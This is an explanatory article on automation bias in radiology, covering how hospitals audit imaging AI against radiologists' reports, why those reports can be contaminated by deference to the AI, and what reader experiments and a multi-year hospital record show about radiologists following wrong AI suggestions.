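# Automation bias in radiology and audits that use radiologists' reports as the reference

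## How hospitals check radiology AI against radiologists' reports

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence would have led to a better answer. Radiologists now often work with software that also interprets medical images, and the bias can lead them into two kinds of mistake. They make an omission error when they miss a fracture because the software did not flag it, and a commission error when they report a fracture that is not there because the software flagged it. Either mistake can harm the patient. It can also make the software look more accurate than it is, because many hospitals judge such software by comparing its output with radiologists' reports, and a report that repeats the software's mistake counts as evidence that the software was right.

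### What the software produces, and when the radiologist sees it

The American College of Radiology distinguishes several kinds of imaging AI in its 2026 practice parameter (a statement of recommended practice), issued with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Detection software marks suspicious spots on an image. Triage software reorders the worklist of unread examinations so that a scan with a suspected bleed moves to the top. Diagnostic software assesses what a finding is, often by giving a score, and quantification software measures lesions or organs. Generative tools write text, including parts of the report.

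These outputs reach the radiologist at different moments. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, a 2022 study, describes the usual routes: flags and pop-up widgets that point to urgent cases, extra images that the software adds next to the scan in the hospital's picture archive, and an automated second reading meant to catch what the radiologist missed. A triage flag therefore arrives before the radiologist opens the scan, a mark on an extra image is there during the reading, and a second-reader alert comes after the radiologist has formed a first opinion.

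After reading the images, the radiologist signs a final report stating what they show. The report normally has a findings section, which describes the images in detail, and a shorter impression, which gives the conclusions. Kottler (2024), in *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology*, describes a generative model that drafts the impression from the radiologist's findings, after which the radiologist edits the draft. In a check of 3,000 reports, 4.8% of the drafts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 1.0% of the edited versions.

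### The arithmetic of an audit

Calculating a test's accuracy requires a reference standard, a source whose answers are treated as correct. As an example with invented figures, suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on 1,000 chest X-rays to look for pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.

| | Reference: pneumothorax | Reference: no pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
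| **AI flags it** | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| **AI does not flag it** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the AI flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the AI leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). The other two standard measures are positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct (90 of 135, about 67%), and negative predictive value, the share of unflagged examinations that are clear (855 of 865, about 99%).

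The predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to 27%.

Concordance is the share of examinations in which the AI output and the final report agree, whether or not both are right. If the reference in the table is the final report, concordance is 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%. Concordance makes almost any tool that looks for a rare condition seem better than it is. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, software that never flags anything will still agree with a perfect set of reports 98% of the time.

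All of these measures depend on the reference putting each patient in the correct column. If it puts a patient in the wrong one, the calculations will not reveal the error.

### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

An AI tool's performance can change after a hospital buys it, as scanners, software versions and patients change. In its guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate, so that the tool flagged nearly half of all studies. Staff notice a failure that large without an audit, but they are much less likely to notice when a tool begins to miss a few more cases a month. Regular audits are largely meant to catch these smaller failures.

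The College recommends that departments regularly compare AI outputs with a reference standard where they can, ideally "pathology results or final patient outcome". It permits the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute.

The College's worked example, an audit of a pneumothorax tool, uses the radiologist's report as the reference. A department may first run the tool in shadow mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, and then repeat the audit in live use. The College offers two versions.

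In the simple version, staff collect every chest X-ray that the AI flagged over some period. They use each image and its original report to decide whether the flag was correct, then calculate the positive predictive value. They also check the emergency department's notes to see whether staff there had already recognised the pneumothorax before the report arrived. Nobody looks at the unflagged X-rays, so this version cannot measure sensitivity and would not show if the tool were missing half of all cases.

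The in-depth version covers the unflagged examinations too, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Staff use a keyword search or language-processing software to find the reports that mention a pneumothorax, leaving out negative statements such as "no pneumothorax".
2. They match each report to the AI's output for the same X-ray.
3. Where the two disagree, someone reviews the case to establish the truth. The College would ideally have expert radiologists do this, a step known as adjudication.
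4. Staff put each case into one of four classes. If AI and report agree that there is a pneumothorax, the case is a true positive, and if they agree that there is none, it is a true negative. A flag that the report does not confirm is a false positive. A pneumothorax that is in the report but that the AI missed is a false negative.
5. They calculate sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values from the totals.

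Cases where the AI and the report agree go straight into two of the four cells. In the invented example above, reviewers would look at the 55 X-rays on which the AI and the report differ, and the other 945 would count as correct without anyone looking at the images again. The College says manual review should establish the truth when a department calculates measures such as sensitivity, but it relaxes this for audits that only follow trends. It does not specify whether manual review should include cases where the AI and the report agree, and under the protocol, reviewers see only the discrepancies.

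The class definitions also have a smaller gap. If the AI flags a pneumothorax that the report does not mention, and the adjudicator finds that the AI was right, the case is still a false positive under the definitions because the report did not confirm it. A sensible auditor would presumably reclassify the case, but two departments following the same protocol could count it differently.

### Why auditors use the report anyway

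Hospitals check radiology AI against radiologists' reports mainly because this takes less work than the alternatives. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with two of them. Reviewing past records and images by hand takes more expert time than departments can spare. Radiologists often resist being asked to mark each AI result as right or wrong while they work, and many do not comply. The final report already exists for every examination, a qualified doctor has signed it, and software can read it.

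Large language models have made it easier to compare AI results with radiologists' reports. In an April 2024 account of one of its webinars, SIIM, the imaging informatics society, reported that the neuroradiologist Walter Wiggins explained how a private version of ChatGPT could extract structured findings from reports. His team was exploring treating the radiologist's impression as "a soft label or ground truth" and sending disagreements with the AI for adjudication. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* quotes Wiggins on other uses of the comparison, including testing a tool before purchase and curating data to train new models. Errors in the reports could therefore affect the training of new tools as well as the audit of current ones.

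The method has since become a national service in the United States through Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). Hospitals send it their AI results and the text of their reports with patients' identities removed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry attaches a question to each report, such as whether the radiologist reports an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), and a commercial language model answers "positive" or "negative". The registry then calculates how often these answers agree with the imaging AI and shows each hospital how it compares with similar sites. According to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the service covers twelve uses, including haemorrhage, pneumothorax, spinal fracture and breast density, and hospitals can investigate cases of disagreement locally.

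The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred them and no radiologist annotated them. The term therefore covers possible errors in the model's reading of the report, but not errors in the report itself. The practice parameter is even less specific. It calls for practices to establish a monitoring mechanism and use performance reports, but its section on monitoring does not specify a reference standard.

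People who receive the results tend to read them as accuracy figures. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), an early use of language models to monitor deployed tools, reported a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 90.3% for a haemorrhage tool, and compared them with the 93.6% and 92.3% reported when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. The reliability of that comparison depends on the reference used for each set of figures.

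### An audit of 332,809 head scans

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these audits. It covered 332,809 head CT examinations from 37 American radiology practices, performed between December 2023 and May 2024. A commercial tool made by Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them, about 4%, for haemorrhage. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports.

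To test the method, radiologists reviewed 200 randomly drawn cases. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a trade summary of the study, the AI had flagged all 200 cases, and the reviewers did not see its output. Carey reported in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the AI and the reports agreed in 60% of the sample. According to Carey's breakdown of the disagreements, the AI had found a real haemorrhage that the radiologist missed in seven cases (3.5% of the sample), and ChatGPT had made an extraction error in one (0.5%). The remaining disagreements were false alarms by the AI.

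Because the AI had flagged every case in the sample, the 60% is also the tool's positive predictive value measured against the reports. Counting the seven bleeds that radiologists missed and the one extraction error as correct AI flags raises the figure to about 64%. In this sample, relying on the reports made the AI look slightly worse than it was. Mistakes that radiologists make independently of the AI have that effect, and a hospital that reviews the cases where the AI and the report disagree will find them.

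The reviewers also found one case of the opposite kind, in which a radiologist had deferred to an incorrect AI flag. An audit that only compared outputs with reports would have recorded it as a true positive. The abstract gives the AI-assisted radiologists a specificity of 1, or no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with this case. The figure of one in 200 counts only commission errors. The sample included none of the 319,240 examinations that the AI had left unflagged, so the reviewers could not have found any haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

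Kottler and Wiggins are among the study's authors. Kottler disclosed part-ownership of Radiology Partners, whose practices supplied the scans and which holds a minority stake in Aidoc.

### Errors in reading the report and errors in the report

This kind of audit can go wrong if the software that extracts findings misreads the radiologist's report, or if the report itself is wrong about the patient.

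Studies have found low rates of extraction error when the report text is clear. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o correctly extracted 60,618 of 61,488 labels (98.6%) from reports on arm and shoulder X-rays. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) ran the newer GPT-5.4 on 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset and found 96.4% agreement with the dataset's existing labels. Radiologists who reviewed a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-5.4's label in 72 of 97 cases, which suggests that errors in the existing labels caused many of the disagreements.

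The remaining mistakes are often simple. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* describes models that counted findings from earlier scans as current, even when instructed to leave them out. In Flanders and colleagues' audit of 29,766 head CTs from fourteen hospitals, models often mistook a scalp bruise for bleeding inside the skull because the prompt did not explain the difference.

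In the study by Flanders and colleagues, two radiologists also read 1,726 impressions, mostly from cases where the AI and the extracted label disagreed, and judged 236 of them (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to count as positive or negative. An auditor cannot classify an impression that reads only "no change", for example, without the previous report. The choice of extraction method also altered the apparent quality of the imaging AI. The researchers scored the AI with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which condenses a two-by-two table into one number, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the same scans, reports and AI outputs, the score was 0.571 when the report labels came from a vote among nine language models and 0.522 when they came from GPT-4o alone.

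Better language models and clearer prompts can reduce extraction errors, and auditors can measure those that remain by having people read a sample of the same reports. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a study of tools that detect blood clots in the lungs, set aside 200 annotated reports for this purpose, half of them adjudicated by three senior radiologists. This kind of check shows whether the software extracted the reports' findings correctly, but it doesn't catch radiologists' mistakes, because the label will still be wrong if the report is. In the sample that Rohren and colleagues reviewed, radiologists' misses outnumbered extraction errors seven to one.

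### What the FDA has asked

American regulators have taken an interest in monitoring but have not yet settled how hospitals should do it. The FDA hosts a slide deck by Kottler, dated 21 November 2024, that gives Kottler's views, not the agency's. It lists six ways to monitor generative AI in radiology and the "ground truth" (the deck's quotation marks) that each relies on. Automated monitoring uses the radiology report, and Kottler describes it as scalable and continuous but with an inherent error rate. Expert monitoring uses a consensus of radiologists. It is expensive and intermittent, but Kottler lists "detects human automation bias" as one of its strengths and does not list this for automated monitoring.

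In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how organisations measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It also asked how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, and how clinicians' behaviour affects a device's performance over time. It did not ask directly about the reference standard, but it did ask which data sources people use. The FDA described the document as a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it again invited views on monitoring devices after they reach the market.

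### The report's author had seen the AI's output

A reference standard is supposed to be independent of the test it is used to evaluate, but in most departments where AI is in clinical use, the radiologist's report is not independent of the AI. Flanders and colleagues state that radiologists had every AI result available when they dictated, and they acknowledge "an element of incorporation bias", which occurs when a reference standard partly incorporates the result of the test. The radiologists in the study by Rohren and colleagues also worked with Aidoc's help. The dependence is even clearer when AI drafts the impression, because the final text is an edited version of that draft.

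A reference standard is contaminated if it was influenced by the AI output it is used to judge. This distorts an audit when the AI was wrong and the report followed it, but the radiologist alone would have been right. Because the AI and the report agree, such a case would count as a true positive or a true negative under the Royal College's protocol, and nobody would review the images. Contamination does no damage when the AI was right, or when the radiologist noticed its error and overruled it. The reliability of an audit's figures therefore depends on how often radiologists accept a wrong suggestion.

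## What experiments show when the AI suggestion is wrong

The deference rate is the share of cases in which the radiologist's report follows a wrong AI suggestion, counting only cases the radiologist would have read correctly without the AI. The rate for AI misses may be very different from the rate for AI false alarms. To estimate either, researchers need a reading of each image with the AI, a reading without it, and a reliable diagnosis from another source. Routine practice rarely provides all three, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which radiologists read old images.

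### Earlier experiments with invented suggestions

The best-known of these experiments is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The radiologists were told that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

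When the AI suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These numbers don't give a deference rate, because every reading came with a suggestion. The study compares different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the drop comes from the images. Nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the study measured how radiologists respond to purported advice, not to a tool in clinical use.

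Several of the same researchers ran a larger online version, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In it, 92 radiologists scored each breast on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. More than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week. This experiment too had no group working entirely without AI.

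*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include an unaided reading. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read it aloud. The researchers had again invented the AI results, and made 12 of them wrong by labeling four cancers "Normal" and eight clear X-rays "Abnormal".

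On the four cancers, the radiologists missed 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the session presented the AI results. On the eight clear X-rays, they asked for an unnecessary CT in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it. The evidence that errors increased is convincing, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The analysis left out one radiologist, who had guessed that the experiment was about the readers. The remaining five radiologists read four cancers each, which gave 20 cancer readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%.

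Bernstein and colleagues cite a similar finding about missed cancers from a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and others on computer-aided detection (CAD), the older generation of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% in a separate group reading without it.

### Newer experiments

Invented AI suggestions may not resemble the mistakes that real software makes, so Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial mammography tool made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. Pathology or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms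 that the tool had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The typical reader found ten of them alone and five or six with the AI. On the 14 false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The abstract by Taib and colleagues links the shorter fixations to the AI's false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full paper in *Radiology*, links them to the AI's misses. Both changes are small compared with the loss of almost half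 of the cancers that readers had found alone. Less searching may partly explain that loss, but a reader can also look straight at a cancer and dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how an AI tool's false alarms affect people reading brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without a commercial AI tool, which had raised at least one false alarm on ten of them. In each session, the readers had the AI for half of the scans, so practice was less likely to favour one condition than if the AI had always come second.

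The effect varied with the readers' experience. Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience rated the falsely flagged artery "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it. Three board-certified radiologists gave the "certainly" rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three board-certified neuroradiologists gave it 19 times in both conditions.

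Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm. The readers' feedback suggests that such a test would have been worthwhile, because many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

A 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, measured how often radiologists follow wrong AI suggestions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds, first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists saw the suggestion before forming an opinion in half of the altered readings and after forming one in the other half.

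With the AI alone, radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before giving their own opinion. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct first opinion in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second figure approximates a deference rate but is probably too low, because some of the 180 first opinions must already have been wrong and should not be in the denominator.

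For studies that compare readings with and without AI, we can roughly estimate how often a wrong suggestion turns a right answer into a wrong one by dividing the drop in the share of right answers by the share that were right without AI.

| Experiment | AI error | Right without AI | Right with AI | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and others (2004) | Miss | 46% | 21% | 54% |
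| Bernstein and colleagues | Miss | 97.3% | 67.0% | 31% |
| Taib and colleagues | Miss | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm | 48.6% | 14.0% | 71% |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 21% | 39% | None (net gain) |

The rows for Bernstein and colleagues use the session with the strongest effect. The percentages in the last column are net figures, so a reader who switched from wrong to right cancels out one who switched from right to wrong. Radiologists also sometimes change their minds on a second look without AI. Still, the three estimates for AI misses all fall between roughly a third and a half, while there is no typical figure for false alarms.

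### Why the results on false alarms conflict

Taib's readers did better on the AI's false alarms, while Bernstein's did much worse. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but I doubt that any one of them explains it fully.

Readers' accuracy without AI differed between the two studies. Without AI, Taib's readers wrongly recalled about four in five of the women whose normal mammograms had triggered a false alarm from the software, so these images evidently looked suspicious to people too. The typical reader got only three of the 14 right, which left few answers that a false alarm could make wrong and 11 that could improve. Bernstein's readers were right on about half of the clear X-rays, so a false "Abnormal" could turn a larger share of their answers from right to wrong.

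I think the most important difference is how the AI displayed its output. Bernstein's readers saw one word for the whole image, with no indication of doubt. The Lunit tool marked each region that scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100, and showed the score. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms, on which the tool showed three prompts with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on this mammogram without AI, and two did with AI. A score of 35 may well have reassured a reader who was already worried about that spot. If many of the 14 false alarms looked like this one, readers could have followed the AI and become more accurate, even though the study classed its output as wrong.

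Reading order could also have contributed, because Taib's readers always had the AI in the second round. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by then, specificity would have gone up and sensitivity would have gone down, as happened on the cases the AI got wrong. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have revealed such a shift. Bernstein's readers also worked without AI first, but they asked for more scans on the clear X-rays later, so growing reluctance cannot explain that result.

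The readers' experience and the question they were asked may also matter. Taib's readers were screening specialists, and the specialists in Kim's study also resisted false alarms. Bernstein asked readers only whether a patient should have a CT scan, and agreeing to one more scan is an easy way to follow a warning.

Auditors therefore should not use the rate at which radiologists defer to one tool's false alarms to estimate the rate for a tool that displays its results differently.

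### Radiologists give AI too little weight on average

The largest experiment appears to contradict all this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a working paper they revised in November 2025. For each possible condition, participants estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from an academic model called CheXpert, both, or neither. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard.

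The model was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to them, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%. Seeing the predictions did not improve participants' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists put on each source of information. Their model is a modified form of Bayes' rule:

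log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI gives such a prediction when the condition is present divided by how often it does so when the condition is absent. If radiologists combined the two sources perfectly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation rather than a probability.

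Radiologists who underweight the AI on average can still be misled by it when it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist alone puts the probability of some condition at 40%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median participant treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies following up whenever the probability is above one third, as it is here. Now suppose the AI gives a low score, one that is ten times as common in patients without the condition as in patients with it. Using the estimated weights, and leaving out the statistical model's constant term, the radiologist's probability drops to 28%, so the radiologist no longer orders a follow-up. At full weight, and treating the two sources as independent, it would have dropped to about 6%. If the patient does have the condition, the radiologist has made an omission error despite giving the AI's evidence limited weight.

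Part of the apparent contradiction comes from how "automation bias" is defined. Agarwal and colleagues use the term only when *b* is larger than *d*, meaning that a person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading. The radiologist in the example gives the AI too little weight, but still follows a wrong suggestion where their own judgement would have led to a better answer. Even a perfectly rational reader would copy some AI errors, because generally reliable evidence is sometimes misleading. Those errors contaminate the reference standard just as much as errors copied through carelessness.

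Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which explains why accuracy did not improve. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives a patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that is mild evidence that the condition is present. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow, and the AI usually gives 80% when such a shadow is real, then 30% is evidence against the condition. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% led radiologists to raise their estimates on average, when a correct calculation would have lowered them.

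The researchers sorted the readings by how this mistake should affect them, and measured the change in error on a scale from 0 to 1:

- In 24.7% of readings, radiologists should have moved in the right direction without going too far. Their error fell by 0.111.
- In 53.8%, they should have moved in the right direction but possibly too far. Their error rose by 0.033.
- In 21.5%, they should have moved in the wrong direction. Their error rose by 0.043.

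When weighted by frequency, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly, so the average effect can be close to zero even when the effects on particular patients are large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that showing people an informative AI prediction can make their decisions worse if they treat overlapping information as independent.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of the radiologists in the experiment and measured error in points from 0 to 100. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. The first group had 176,130 assessments and the second had only 371, so the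 harm barely changes an overall average.

Yu and colleagues also found that predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. This fits Bernstein's result on false alarms better than it fits Taib's. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this, since the patients whose predictions were too high differed from the others in other ways.

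Radiologists can still perform better overall with AI. In Kim's study, sensitivity across all readers rose from 0.88 to 0.97 with the AI, while specificity stayed at 0.79. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. In a trade report on the study, Hall (2025) describes a 4% gain in the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers' scores separate women with cancer from women without it, and no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, readers with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the flags are right, but it also means that readers spend less time on the areas where the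 AI has missed a cancer.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The most encouraging result came from heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In the Milan study, readers followed fewer altered suggestions when they had heat maps. The share fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference between readers with and without heat maps, and adding a chart of the features behind each suggestion did not help either.

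I would give the negative result more weight than the headline figures suggest. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues assigned radiologists to the groups at random. In the Milan study, everyone had the heat maps in the last round, after two earlier rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than a real tool's mistakes. The researchers altered the suggested category, but a heat map produced by the original model would still have reflected its original assessment. Unless they altered the maps as well, a mismatch between the map and the category could have given the error away. When a real tool makes a mistake, its heat map comes from the same mistaken analysis. The online study's heat maps have a weakness too, because a senior radiologist drew them by hand. Pesapane also cautions in *What should we teach radiology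 residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Bernstein and colleagues tested a simpler aid, a box around the suspicious area. Among cancers the AI had called normal, the share that readers missed fell from 33.0% without boxes to 20.7% in the session with boxes. These cancers had no box, so any benefit must have been indirect. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images left readers with more attention for the images without them. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may again explain the improvement.

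Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed participants a video about the pitfalls of AI, its strengths, or both, and showed another group no video. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Hiding the AI's suggestion until readers clicked a button did not help much either, as they clicked it in 84% of tasks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, offering some participants a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy also made no significant difference.

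Experience offers some protection, but the evidence is uneven. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers chose the wrong category for 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, compared with 80.2% for inexperienced readers. In Milan, the two most experienced readers followed 30.0% of the altered suggestions that came first, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor specialisation in chest imaging predicted how much AI helped or harmed a radiologist. Their measure covers both right and wrong suggestions, so experienced readers could still be better at resisting the wrong ones.

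Two of Bernstein's sessions differed only in whether the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. When they thought it would, they ordered unnecessary scans on 86.0% of the false alarms, compared with 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. Missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, though that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a lawyer might later see a disagreement. Two radiologists in Kim's study similarly said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag they doubted. An audit can compare the AI with the report only if someone keeps the AI's output, but keeping it where radiologists expect others to find it may make their reports agree with the AI more often.

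### What laboratory studies cannot settle

These experiments include far more AI errors than a useful tool would make, because researchers need enough errors to study. The AI was wrong on 13% of X-rays in Bernstein's experiment, 30% of mammograms in the Milan experiment, and 47% of Taib's test set. A radiologist who sees an error in every third case has good reason to become suspicious. In that respect, the experiments could understate the problem, because radiologists may stop checking a tool that has been right for months.

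Planted errors may also occur in different cases from those a real tool gets wrong. A real tool tends to make mistakes on faint or unusual findings, which radiologists often miss without AI. When a radiologist would have missed the finding alone, the case does not count towards the deference rate. The number of errors a department copies therefore depends on how often the AI and its radiologists would get the same cases wrong, which planted errors cannot measure.

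Disease is also far too common in these experiments to represent screening. Half of Bernstein's patients and two thirds of Taib's had cancer, but the figure in screening is typically below 1%. When almost every patient is healthy, radiologists expect normal scans and the AI's "normal" results are nearly always correct, which could make its misses even harder to catch. But radiologists could learn to ignore the AI's flags if most of them are false alarms. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for aneurysm software. If 2% of people have an aneurysm, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

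No patient depended on these readings, and the participants knew it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the real effect is probably larger than the one they measured, partly because they planted errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to get right. That is plausible for the four cancers, but their readers were wrong on half of the clear X-rays before AI was involved. In clinical work, interruptions and time pressure should make deference more likely, while access to earlier scans, the patient's history and colleagues should make it less likely. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

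The experiments are too short to show how radiologists' habits change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags for blood clots in the lungs at first, but only 12% by the second year.

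## Whether reports in routine practice move toward the AI

The hospital system where radiologists came to reject fewer flags provides a five-year record of how they report with an AI tool in daily use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis collected 117,063 CT scans that its doctors ordered between 2012 and 2024 for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites adopted the same FDA-cleared tool. The three largest, which performed 75% of the scans, started in August and September 2019, and the other five started between July 2020 and July 2022.

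The tool gives a yes-or-no answer for each scan. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious slice and a heat map. If it doesn't, the scan keeps its place and a grey indicator appears. The researchers used language-processing software to extract the radiologist's diagnosis from each report. They matched these diagnoses to AI results for 53,880 scans, or 86% of those performed after the tool arrived.

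Radiologists initially rejected the AI's finding in nearly 30% of the scans it flagged for a clot. That share fell to 12% or 13% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

### What an auditor would conclude

Nobody independently checked which of these patients had clots. An auditor who used the reports as the reference standard would see the tool's positive predictive value rise from about 70% to about 87%, and might well conclude that the tool had improved.

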